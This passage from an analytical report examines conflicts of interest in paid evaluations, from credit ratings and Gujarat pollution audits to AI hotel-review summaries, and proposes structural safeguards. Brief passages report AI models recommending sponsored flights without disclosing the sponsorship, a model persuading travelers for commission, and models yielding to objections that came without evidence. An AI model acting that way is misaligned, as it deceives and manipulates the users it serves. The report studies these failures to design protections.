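Later research found possible benefits. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act*, report that companies' financial fundamentals explained their ratings much better after the Act. They had predicted this because an agency that fears regulators and lawsuits should rely more on figures that others can verify. Relying on such figures leaves less room for favors like the generous adjustments to CDO grades, but also less room for an analyst's own knowledge of a company, which may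 be why downgrades became less informative.

When S&P and Moody's place a company on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, a third rating, usually from Fitch, can decide which side it falls on. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that after Dodd-Frank, companies near the line were less likely to ask for a third rating, and that it had much less effect on their borrowing costs. This suggests that the reforms reduced rating shopping, though companies may simply have had less to gain from a third rating once regulators stopped relying on ratings.

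Tougher ratings also had a downside for companies. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones and found that the low-rated companies significantly reduced their borrowing and investment after the Act. The paper attributes this to fear of a further downgrade. Some of the borrowing they gave up may have been unwise, but false warnings would also have discouraged sound companies from investing.

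### Sharing data with agencies nobody hired

The SEC had already tried another approach in November 2009, when it amended Rule 17g-5 for complex products such as CDOs. An agency hired to rate such a product must list it on a password-protected website, with the issuer's name, the type of product, the date the rating process began and a link to the underlying data, according to the SEC. The bank arranging the deal must promise to give other registered agencies the same information it gives the hired agency, at the same time.

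*Overview of Rule 17g-5*, from the law firm Chapman and Cutler, describes the rule's aim as encouraging unsolicited ratings, which an agency publishes without being hired. If the hired agency inflated a grade, a competitor with the same data could publicly contradict it. An issuer would also gain less from shopping for a favorable rating, because an agency it had rejected could still publish an opinion.

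The drawback of Rule 17g-5 is that the competitor would have to analyze a complicated deal for no fee and might annoy a bank whose next deal it hoped to rate. Doubts about the rule began early and remained ten years later, according to the software company Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* In GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5*, the director of the SEC's ratings office hinted that the SEC might re-evaluate whether the rule works. It is unclear how many unsolicited ratings the rule has produced, and without that number there is little reason to credit it with restraining ratings inflation.

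### Europe's rules on second ratings, rotation and ownership

The EU's 2013 regulation requires issuers that want a rating for a complex product to hire at least two agencies, which must work independently of each other. This makes it harder for issuers to publish one favorable opinion and hide the rest. It protects less against catering, because a second top rating did not indicate that a CDO was safer.

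The regulation also requires issuers of resecuritizations, which are bundles made from pieces of earlier bundles, to change agencies periodically, on the theory that an agency has less reason to please a client it will soon lose. An agency may rate new resecuritizations from the same source for up to four years and must then take a break. In 2017, another EU law banned most new resecuritizations, so the rotation rule now rarely applies.

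The ownership rules deal with the kind of shareholder influence that Kedia and colleagues found at Moody's. An agency may not issue a rating for a company if the same shareholder owns 10% or more of both. With some exceptions, an investor that owns at least 5% of one agency can't own 5% or more of another. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises agencies in the EU, has fined Fitch (about €5.1 million in 2019) and Moody's (about €3.7 million in 2021) over conflicts involving shareholders. The fines are evidence that breaches continued and that the regulator could detect them, but not that ratings became more accurate.

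### The proposal to assign agencies

In May 2010, the US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota that would have stopped issuers of complex financial products from choosing the agency that first rated them. A board with a majority of investor representatives would have assigned an agency to each new product. The issuer would still have paid, but it couldn't have threatened to hire another agency that would give a higher rating. The board could also have considered the agencies' past accuracy when assigning ratings.

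The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with a study. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC has to introduce the assignment system unless it decides that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors.

The SEC delivered the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5 and new ways of paying agencies, and it recommended a roundtable as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that SEC staff wanted more research before deciding. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but has never set up the assignment system, although nobody had shown that it would fail. The U.S. Code still contained the clause, *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, in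 May 2026.

There were good reasons to hesitate about having a board assign ratings work. An agency that receives work by assignment has less reason to improve its methods unless the board rewards accuracy, which is hard to measure because highly rated bonds rarely default. Agencies might also copy one another to avoid standing out. Investors could mistake the board's choice for a government endorsement, even though Congress wanted them to depend less on ratings. An issuer unhappy with the assigned rating could still have bought a second one from an agency it preferred.

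### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Something close to Franken's proposal was properly tested on auditors instead of rating agencies. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. From 1996, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares this system with an alternative that the researchers designed with the regulator.

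Under the existing system, auditors already needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements, which suggests that rotation and licensing alone are not enough to ensure accurate audits.

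The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, typically within about 10 days.
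- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

Δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged the scores separately for water and air pollutants, then took the average of the two. If an auditor reported 140 where the college measured 200, and s was 100, the score for that pollutant would be −0.6. A score of zero means that the readings matched.

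Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants that still hired their own auditors and found widespread false reporting. Auditors had reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter at 73% of plants. The repeat measurements put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

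The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some continued, since auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed what auditors reported, rather than the selection of more honest auditors. The evidence is a little weaker when the comparison also accounts for the repeat measurements, because few plants had both kinds of measurement, so the result could be due to chance.

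Pollution also fell at the plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network Duflo and her colleagues belong to, describes this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine and should count in full.

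Honest reports led mainly the dirtiest plants to improve, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. These were the plants the regulator was most likely to act against. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit.

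The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still write a false report. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would bring in clients if auditors were not assigned at random.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Pollution readings in the assigned auditors' reports had been falling, but they jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that the auditors reported more honestly, though something else could have changed at the same time.

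Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They caution that the experiment lasted only two years, and that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now chooses the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits a plant. Plants again pay for their own audits, but the price is fixed and they can't choose the auditor.

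The method would be harder to apply to credit ratings. A second team can measure the same chimney 10 days later, but checking whether a bond deserved its AAA rating takes longer.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Investment banks publish research on companies' shares and also earn fees from some of those companies, for example by helping them sell new stock. Cook recounts in *Time to Move On* that 12 firms published biased research during the dot-com boom to please banking clients. The SEC and other authorities settled with most of them in 2003 and the rest in 2004.

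The settlement left research and banking in the same companies but put barriers between them. Banks had to restrict contact between analysts and bankers, pay for independent research and disclose conflicts in a standard form, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A chaperone had to be present when analysts and bankers communicated.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the 2003 Global Settlement and related rules, analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. They were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations in general became less informative. Because several rules changed around the same time, the study can't isolate the effect of the settlement.

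The settlement's special restrictions have ended. The SEC agreed to drop them in December 2025 (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court approved the change. A broader rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has been in place since 2015 and covers more than 250 additional firms. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, and bars analysts from soliciting banking business, but it doesn't require a chaperone for every conversation between the two.

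Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that dropping the settlement could corrupt research again. Cook, who heads FINRA, replied that the chaperones had not prevented misconduct. In 2014, analysts at several firms under the settlement improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares, as did an analyst at a firm outside it. Cook is defending his own organization's rules, but the 2014 case shows that barriers between departments can fail even under court supervision.

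### Which reforms worked

The Gujarat package has the strongest evidence of success, because a randomized experiment showed fewer false reports and less pollution. Separating stock research from banking probably reduced favoritism, with some loss of information. Dodd-Frank may have discouraged companies from seeking a third rating, but it didn't make corporate ratings more accurate. The law's plan to hold agencies liable for ratings in registration statements failed when the SEC suspended it. The sales rules and Europe's ownership rules have led to penalties, but there is no comparable evidence that they improved ratings.

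The United States has never tried assigning rating agencies to issuers. Gujarat's results make the idea more promising, but they also suggest that assignment would need to be combined with fixed fees and independent checks. Without such checks, an assigned agency would have less reason to flatter the issuer but little reason to do careful work.

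## What laws and company policies require of paid summaries

A law can require a platform to avoid misleading its readers, to tell them who pays it, or to keep the payment from affecting its summaries. Meeting one of these duties doesn't satisfy the others. A hotel site that prints "hotels pay us commission" above a summary has disclosed the payment, but the summary may still mislead readers.

Consumer law in the US, the EU and the UK bans deception in general terms and requires disclosure of some payments. Rules against letting payment influence a judgment mostly apply to a few regulated professions, such as the rating agencies that must keep sales considerations out of their ratings.

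### Rankings sold as objective

The main US consumer protection law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. It doesn't have to prove intent either, so a summary can be deceptive even if nobody meant to favor a client.

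The FTC applied Section 5 to paid evaluations in a 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU called its information "objective" and "unbiased" and said that advertisers' payments did not affect it. The FTC alleged that the site sold its rankings to the highest bidder. It also alleged that employees, relatives and other associates of the company had written or made up 90% of its 126 reviews on Trustpilot, all with five stars.

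LendEDU ranked lenders by how much they paid per click, according to *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews* (Mon, 2020). After learning of the FTC's investigation, it added a notice suggesting that payments might affect the ratings, but the FTC considered this insufficient. LendEDU settled for $350,000. The FTC announced that the final order bars the company from misrepresenting how compensation influences "any content", which would include a written summary as well as a ranking.

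The order binds only LendEDU and its operators, and a settlement doesn't create a precedent as a court ruling can. But the case shows how a company's promise can become enforceable. Section 5 didn't require LendEDU to rank lenders without regard to payment, but once LendEDU told readers it did so, breaking that promise was deceptive.

The FTC went further in its Endorsement Guides, which explain how it interprets Section 5 but aren't binding law. The 2023 edition describes a website that accepts money from headphone makers to rank their products higher. The FTC considers this deceptive even if the site never claims to be objective. Disclosing the payments wouldn't be enough, because the payments determine the order. If the site earns referral fees but doesn't sell positions, it should disclose the fees clearly.

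This example is the closest the FTC comes to requiring evaluators to keep payment out of their judgments. It concerns a ranking, so a deployer could argue that it doesn't apply to the tone of a summary. But the reasoning seems to apply to summaries too, because a reader who sees "what guests say" above a paragraph expects guests' opinions to determine its content, just as a reader of a headphone ranking expects quality to determine the order.

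### Reviews the site displays but the summary ignores

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying or selling fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, and suppressing reviews in certain ways. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the rule has no requirements specific to AI but applies to AI-generated reviews. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). By contrast, a company that violates Section 5 of the FTC Act for the first time generally faces no civil penalty.

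The suppression clause covers a business that implies it is showing most or all of the reviews it received while withholding some because they are negative. A hotel site that publishes every complaint but leaves them out of the summary hasn't withheld any reviews. The summary also isn't a consumer review under the rule, because the deployer's system wrote it. The rule would help against a hotel that bought fake reviews to influence the summary, but it does little about a deployer that summarizes genuine reviews too favorably, which leaves that case to Section 5.

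### The FTC's proposal on steering AI

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement about companies that manipulate the output of their AI systems. It argued that consumers reasonably expect these systems to aim for accuracy and objectivity, and that a company may deceive them if it secretly designs its system to pursue something else. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the statement covers undisclosed "ideological or other objectives" but generally not errors that result from the limits of the technology.

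A deployer that told its model to be gentle with hotels that pay high commissions would seem to be pursuing one of those "other objectives". But the FTC's examples concern ideology, public pressure and state laws, not payment. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also allows a company to avoid deception by truthfully disclosing its model's aims. According to Inside Privacy, such a disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect and can't be placed in the terms of service.

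The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal is vague, exceeds the agency's authority, and would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) says the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. These objections are weaker against a case about payment, because the FTC wouldn't need to decide which description of a hotel is correct, only whether the site had concealed that money influenced it.

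The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version as of early December 2026. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency interprets Section 5, and courts could disagree.

### The SEC's withdrawn rule

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use algorithms, including AI models, to predict or guide investors' behavior. A firm would have had to check whether such a system put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it.

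For example, a trading app might recommend risky options because they earn the broker more than ordinary shares. Under the proposal, the broker could have removed its revenue from the factors the algorithm considered, or weighted the investor's interests heavily enough to offset its influence. The same approach could have applied to a broker's AI summaries of investment funds whose managers pay the broker.

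Critics said the SEC's proposal defined technology so broadly that it might cover a spreadsheet. They also objected that securities law has long allowed firms to handle many conflicts through disclosure and consent. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new one if it decided to return to the subject. Advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Neither the proposal nor these duties would cover a hotel site.

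### European rules on rankings, advertisements and reviews

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A marketplace must also explain the main factors that determine its rankings, in a section that consumers can easily reach from the results. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products. A favorable summary on a hotel's own page doesn't move the hotel above its rivals, so these provisions probably don't cover the summary.

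The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and to identify who is behind them and who paid. It defines an advertisement as information that a platform is paid specifically to promote. An ordinary booking commission isn't such a payment, so a favorable summary of a hotel wouldn't need an "Ad" label just because the hotel pays commission. If the hotel bought a package that included more favorable wording, the summary would probably count as an advertisement.

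Platforms must also state in their terms the main parameters of their *recommender systems*, automated systems that suggest information to users or determine its order or prominence. A summarizer that decides which complaints to put first arguably fits this definition, but the EU legislators were mainly thinking of feeds and search results. Even if the duty applies, a platform could comply by explaining that commission influences which themes appear, without making the summary neutral.

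The directive's ban on misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products is more promising. EU legislators give publishing only positive reviews and deleting the negative ones as an example of manipulation. A summary that praises a hotel's restaurants but leaves out widespread reports of food poisoning could misrepresent the reviews, even if every review stays on the page. Leaving out those reports could also be a misleading omission under the directive's general rules, which cover information an average consumer needs to make a decision. Neither argument depends on whether the summary's position is for sale.

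The EU's AI Act adds little here because its transparency rules for AI-generated content require disclosure that AI produced the content, but not that the business being summarized paid the platform.

British law is more explicit about summaries. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans publishing consumer reviews or "consumer review information" in a misleading way, such as by giving positive reviews more prominence than negative ones. Consumer review information includes anything derived from or influenced by reviews, so the ban covers AI summaries of them. It took effect in April 2025 and applies whether or not anyone pays, because it concerns how reviews are presented.

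The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In 2019, under earlier law, Booking.com, Expedia and four other booking sites promised the CMA that they would tell people when the commission a hotel paid had affected its place in the search results. The promise did not cover the text about each hotel. The UK has no general equivalent of the EU's rule on explaining recommender systems.

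### What AI developers promise

AI developers have made public promises about advertising in their own chatbots. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would carry ads below its answers (Fortune, 2026), and it began testing them in February. The company says that the ads don't influence the answers and that the answers stay focused on what is "most helpful" (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It labels the ads as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answer (TestingCatalog, 2026).

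Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) report in *Monetizing Intelligence* that OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026. They add that US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

Anthropic has said it will keep Claude free of advertising, a position AI News contrasts with OpenAI's. Google's chatbot Gemini showed no sponsored ads in spring 2026, though Google hadn't ruled them out, according to Search Engine Land (2026). Google does place ads in the AI Overviews on its search pages, and it extended those ads to desktop users in May 2025, according to Maier and colleagues.

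These promises don't restrict a hotel site that builds a summarizer on one of these models. The companies' rules for model behavior are more relevant because they describe which instructions a deployer may give.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the deployer's instructions and then the user's. A deployer can set the model's tone and limit what it discusses. In the February 2025 version, the model should by default not mislead users, including by withholding information that would materially change their understanding, but a deployer's explicit instruction could override that default. OpenAI's usage policies ban fraud but leave much of the responsibility for following the law with the deployer.

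Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls deployers "operators" and compares them to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow their instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. Operators may restrict what Claude helps with, but they may not turn it against the users it serves. The constitution counts false impressions created by selective framing as deception. On a natural reading, an operator may ask for a cheerful hotel summary but not for one that hides food poisoning from travelers.

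Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. In the flight experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned the sponsor's flight. The documents also focus on conversations between a user and the model. A deployer usually generates summaries before any traveler reads them, so it is less clear which of the protections for users apply.

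### What outsiders can check

People can easily see whether ChatGPT labels its ads and where it puts them, but they will find it much harder to check whether advertising has changed the answer above the ads.

The most detailed public evidence comes from an audit that Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August 2026. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa discussed ChatGPT advertising again for the Brookings Institution, a US policy research organization, focusing on who sees the ads (*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026).

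Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 in the median household income associated with an account. If that pattern holds across the whole range, $50,000 more income would reduce the odds to about 36% of what they were (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between race and seeing ads, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

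The audit can't explain the difference in income. Advertisers may have targeted certain groups, or the simulated users' conversations may have differed. The researchers found that ads were clearly separated from the answers, which supports OpenAI's statement about their placement. They did not test whether answers would have been different without advertisers, so their results neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's main promise.

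OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret the conversation, run the ad auction and serve the winning ad, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). Outsiders can't see whether any information from that system reaches the model that writes the answers. Even if none does, OpenAI could choose between two versions of ChatGPT partly by how much ad revenue each brings in. Whether that would break the promise depends on what "influence" means.

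Company policies can also change quickly. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026 and now allows some health and finance ads, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

Regulators can see more than the public can. The FTC can demand internal documents, including system prompts and test results, during an investigation. The European Commission can require very large platforms, including Booking.com, to explain how their algorithms work. These platforms must also undergo yearly independent audits. Since late 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from them to study systemic risks, such as threats to consumer protection or public health. A researcher could request a summarizer's settings this way, but would have to show that the question fits one of those risks.

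### A hotel with 30 reports of illness

Suppose a booking site has 400 recent reviews of a beach hotel, and 30 of them report food poisoning. The site's AI summary, headed "What guests say", praises the beach and the varied buffet but doesn't mention illness. The hotel pays the site a 20% commission, while most others pay 15%. The hotel hasn't paid for a higher position, and all 400 reviews are on the page.

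How the law applies depends on why the summary leaves out the illness and what the site has told its readers. The table gives the likely answers. No known court ruling addresses a case like this one.

| What the site did | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised that payment never affects summaries, but told the model to go easy on hotels paying 20% | Deceptive, as in LendEDU | Misleading | Misleading, and a banned way to present reviews |
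| Gave the same instruction without making a promise | Probably deceptive | Probably misleading | Probably banned |
| Left out illness because its system reports only the most common themes for every hotel | Unclear | Unclear, though possibly a misleading omission | Possibly banned, whatever the reason |

The law is clearest when the site has broken a promise. A traveler would want to know about food poisoning before booking, so the omission is material, and the site's instruction to the model shows that its promise was false. Adding "we receive commission from hotels" to the bottom of the page would probably not protect the site, because most readers would take that to mean that it earns money from bookings, not that a hotel can pay for a more favorable summary.

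Without a promise, a regulator would have to argue that the heading "What guests say" implies a fair account of the reviews. That reading is reasonable, but the site could reply that it never called the summary complete and that anyone could scroll down to the complaints. The FTC has often rejected the defense that accurate information was available elsewhere, especially when the prominent text gave the opposite impression.

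In the US, the site might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users write. It is unsettled how far that protection extends to the summary, because guests wrote the reviews but the site's system chose what to include and wrote the summary itself. Section 230 would be a weak defense against a claim that the site lied about its own payments.

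The hardest case is the system that reports only common themes. Only 7.5% of the reviews mention illness, so the site can truthfully say it applied the same rule to every hotel. Changing the heading to "What guests mention most" would strengthen its position, because readers would have less reason to expect rare problems to appear. A regulator could still argue that 30 reports of food poisoning are too serious to omit under any heading. Disclosing the hotel's commission wouldn't resolve that argument, because the commission didn't affect what the summary left out.

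## Structural safeguards for a platform that summarizes its clients

Consumer law bans misleading summaries but mostly leaves platforms to work out how to avoid them. A platform can change how it produces summaries or let outsiders make some of the decisions. The table lists ten ways to do this. Nobody has tested any of them on review summaries, so "tested on AI" refers to other tasks, such as recommending flights. "By analogy" marks an untested idea from another setting.

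| Safeguard | Route to bias that it closes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep client status out of every input | Biased prompts and promotional source material | Tested on AI |
| Separate the summary team from sales | Favors requested by account managers | Tested elsewhere, on stock analysts |
| Bar revenue figures from release decisions | Drift toward the version that sells | By analogy |
| Publish the method and log each change | Quiet changes to prompts, settings or models | Publishing a chatbot's instructions: tested on AI. Logs: by analogy |
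| Report serious complaints even when rare | Rules that count only common themes | By analogy |
| Give critics the same right of correction as clients | One-sided corrections | By analogy |
| Review past summaries when a conflict comes to light | Biased text that stays online | By analogy |
| Pay an assigned summarizer from a shared pool | The deployer's control over the text | Tested elsewhere, on pollution auditors |
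| Open the reviews to rivals and readers | Dependence on a single summary | By analogy |
| Let an outside body choose the auditor | Lenient checks by an auditor who wants to be rehired | Tested elsewhere, on pollution auditors |

### Keeping payment out of the text

The easiest safeguard is to withhold payment information from the summarizer. It needs the guest reviews, but not the hotel's commission rate, advertising budget or partner badge. It shouldn't receive the hotel's marketing text either, since drug advertisements influenced the output of models that had no instruction to favor anyone. Software can also replace the hotel's name in the reviews with "the hotel", in case the model favors famous brands.

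Like the flight experiments, a simulation of an online travel agency supports this safeguard. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) told a language model that it was selling trip packages for commission and had it write to travelers about them. Other models played the travelers and judged each package both from the sales message and from a plain list of facts. The sales message led to 7.7 more acceptances per 100 cases than the list when a Qwen model played the traveler, and 3.5 more when a Llama model did. Some of this effect probably came from the sales language rather than from telling the model about the commission. Liu also chose cases in which the traveler was close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary bookings would probably be smaller.

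Withholding client status from the AI fails when another factor correlates with it. If partner hotels have more reviews, a rule that favors hotels with many reviews also favors partners. Withholding it also can't stop an instruction such as "keep the tone constructive" from helping every client on a site where all the hotels pay.

A sales manager could still ask the person who writes the prompt for a favor. The summary team should report to someone without a sales target, and its bonuses shouldn't depend on bookings or keeping clients. When US banks had to separate stock research from investment banking, analysts stopped favoring their banks' clients, though their recommendations became less informative. Separation also costs money, because two teams may need to study the same hotels. Informal pressure can undermine it, as it did at S&P, and the chief executive remains in charge of both teams.

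Even a fully separate team can end up producing flattering summaries if it keeps whichever version brings in more bookings. Liu points out that a message directing a traveler to a worse but more profitable hotel can raise sales as much as one directing them to a better match. Companies do track this kind of figure. Pasola reports that Tripadvisor's head of data and AI said users of its AI features were bringing in two to three times more revenue. The company later said that the figure applied only to a test version of a separate itinerary tool and had "no connection to content integrity".

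A deployer could instead release a new version only if it is more accurate or leaves out fewer serious complaints. This may be the most expensive internal safeguard. In the invented example of six rounds of testing, the site would give up 2,400 bookings per million visitors by keeping its original summaries. The rule could also fail if the team replaces these measures with clicks on "helpful", because readers may enjoy flattering summaries more.

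### Making changes and omissions visible

Rating agencies must publish their methods, but a general description would reveal little about a summarizer. The deployer should publish the system prompt, the rules for selecting reviews, the conditions for showing a summary and the model version. A description can leave out a lot, as Maier and colleagues learned when they rebuilt the flight experiment from the original paper. Their first attempt gave the model that scored the answers too little space to finish its reasoning. They measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected, and they found the fault only by comparing their result with the published figures.

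The change log should cover the model, because a vendor can update a model without renaming it. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, well below the rate in the original study, and they suspect that the model had changed between the two studies.

If a deployer published its method, sellers of fake reviews would learn which words count, so the deployer could reasonably show the details of its fraud filter only to an auditor. The auditor would also need to check that the published prompt is the one in use.

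Requiring summaries to report serious complaints would address the kind of omission Which? found in the case of the Riu Palace. GetYourGuide's summaries and Google's overview of the Riu Palace are partial precedents because both include criticism. The requirement should cover all of a site's AI tools, including chatbots. Tripadvisor's chatbot, Ollie, told Which? that food poisoning at the resort was "quite unlikely".

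The threshold for a warning is hard to set. Suppose 0.2% of guests wrongly blame a hotel for an illness, independently of one another. A safe hotel with 400 reviews would get 0.8 such reports on average. If two reports triggered a warning, about 19% of these hotels would carry one by chance, while a threshold of four would reduce this to about 1%. But a safe hotel with 2,000 reviews would average four false reports, so a threshold of four would put a warning on more than half of them. A better rule would require at least four reports that also make up at least 1% of recent reviews. A person would have to judge smaller hotels, because three reports among 50 reviews could be serious but would not trigger a warning.

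Such a rule gives a hotel's rivals a reason to plant false reports of illness. Accepting reviews only from guests who booked through the site makes planting them more expensive. Whoever checks the reports shouldn't know what the hotel pays the platform.

Guests should also be able to request corrections through the same form as hotels and get an answer by the same deadline. In the audit experiment, models gave in to objections that came without evidence, so Wang recommends allowing a model's judgment to change only when someone presents new evidence. For a hotel summary, that could be a review the system misread or overlooked, but not a hotel's dislike of the word "dated".

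Giving businesses and readers equal rights to complain doesn't produce equal numbers of complaints. In the earlier example, hotels complained so much more than readers that the remaining errors were mostly flattering. Checking a random half of all summaries would catch both flattering and unflattering errors, but it would only halve the imbalance. Asking guests after their stay whether the summary had left out anything important would address the cause, but it would require another email that many will ignore.

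If the deployer finds that a conflict affected its summaries, it should also check the ones it has already published. US law requires a similar look-back review of credit rating agencies. For example, if a hotel site discovered that an employee had been softening summaries for a large advertiser, it could regenerate those summaries and correct the ones that changed. To do this, it would need to keep old prompts, summaries and reviews, which takes storage and creates privacy obligations. The main weakness is that the review begins only after someone finds a conflict, and the deployer has little incentive to look for one.

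### Taking decisions away from the deployer

Under a shared pool, hotel sites would pay into a fund according to how many summaries they display. An independent board would assign each site a summarizer at random and pay the summarizer a fixed fee, regardless of the summary's content. The site would have to show the summary unchanged. The pollution audits in Gujarat worked in a similar way and produced about 80% fewer false reports, but they also included repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy. The summarizers would need similar checks.

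A pool would be hard to set up because sites compete partly on features like summaries, and each would have to give up control of its own. Large sites could dominate the board. A site could also undermine the pool by moving unflattering summaries to the bottom of the page or removing negative reviews before they reach the summarizer.

Open access to the reviews would let competitors, consumer groups and readers' own AI assistants write alternative summaries. The SEC tried something similar when it gave rival rating agencies access to data on complex securities, but the results were unclear. Rating such a security takes a lot of unpaid work, but a language model can summarize 400 reviews cheaply, so the idea may work better for hotels. A reader could also give the model instructions, as the customers did when they asked for a neutral table of flights.

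Maier and colleagues expect comparison sites to limit the harm from sponsored recommendations, as Skyscanner, Kayak and Google Flights did when airfares were hard to compare. But comparison sites also earn money from the companies they list, and Kayak belongs to Booking Holdings. Open access would require the hotel site to give competitors review data it spent years collecting, and to protect reviewers' privacy. Even then, most readers would probably still read the site's own summary.

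An audit by someone the site doesn't select is easier to introduce, because the site keeps its summarizer. The EU requires yearly audits of very large platforms, but the platforms hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants once did. An outside body should instead choose the auditor at random, pay the auditor a fixed fee from the site's contribution, and have someone else repeat part of the work. The auditor also needs access to the live system and the log, because an audit fails if the site can prepare a special version for it.

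### Disclosure

Telling readers about the conflict costs less than any of these changes, and regulators often choose it first, but experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice worse.

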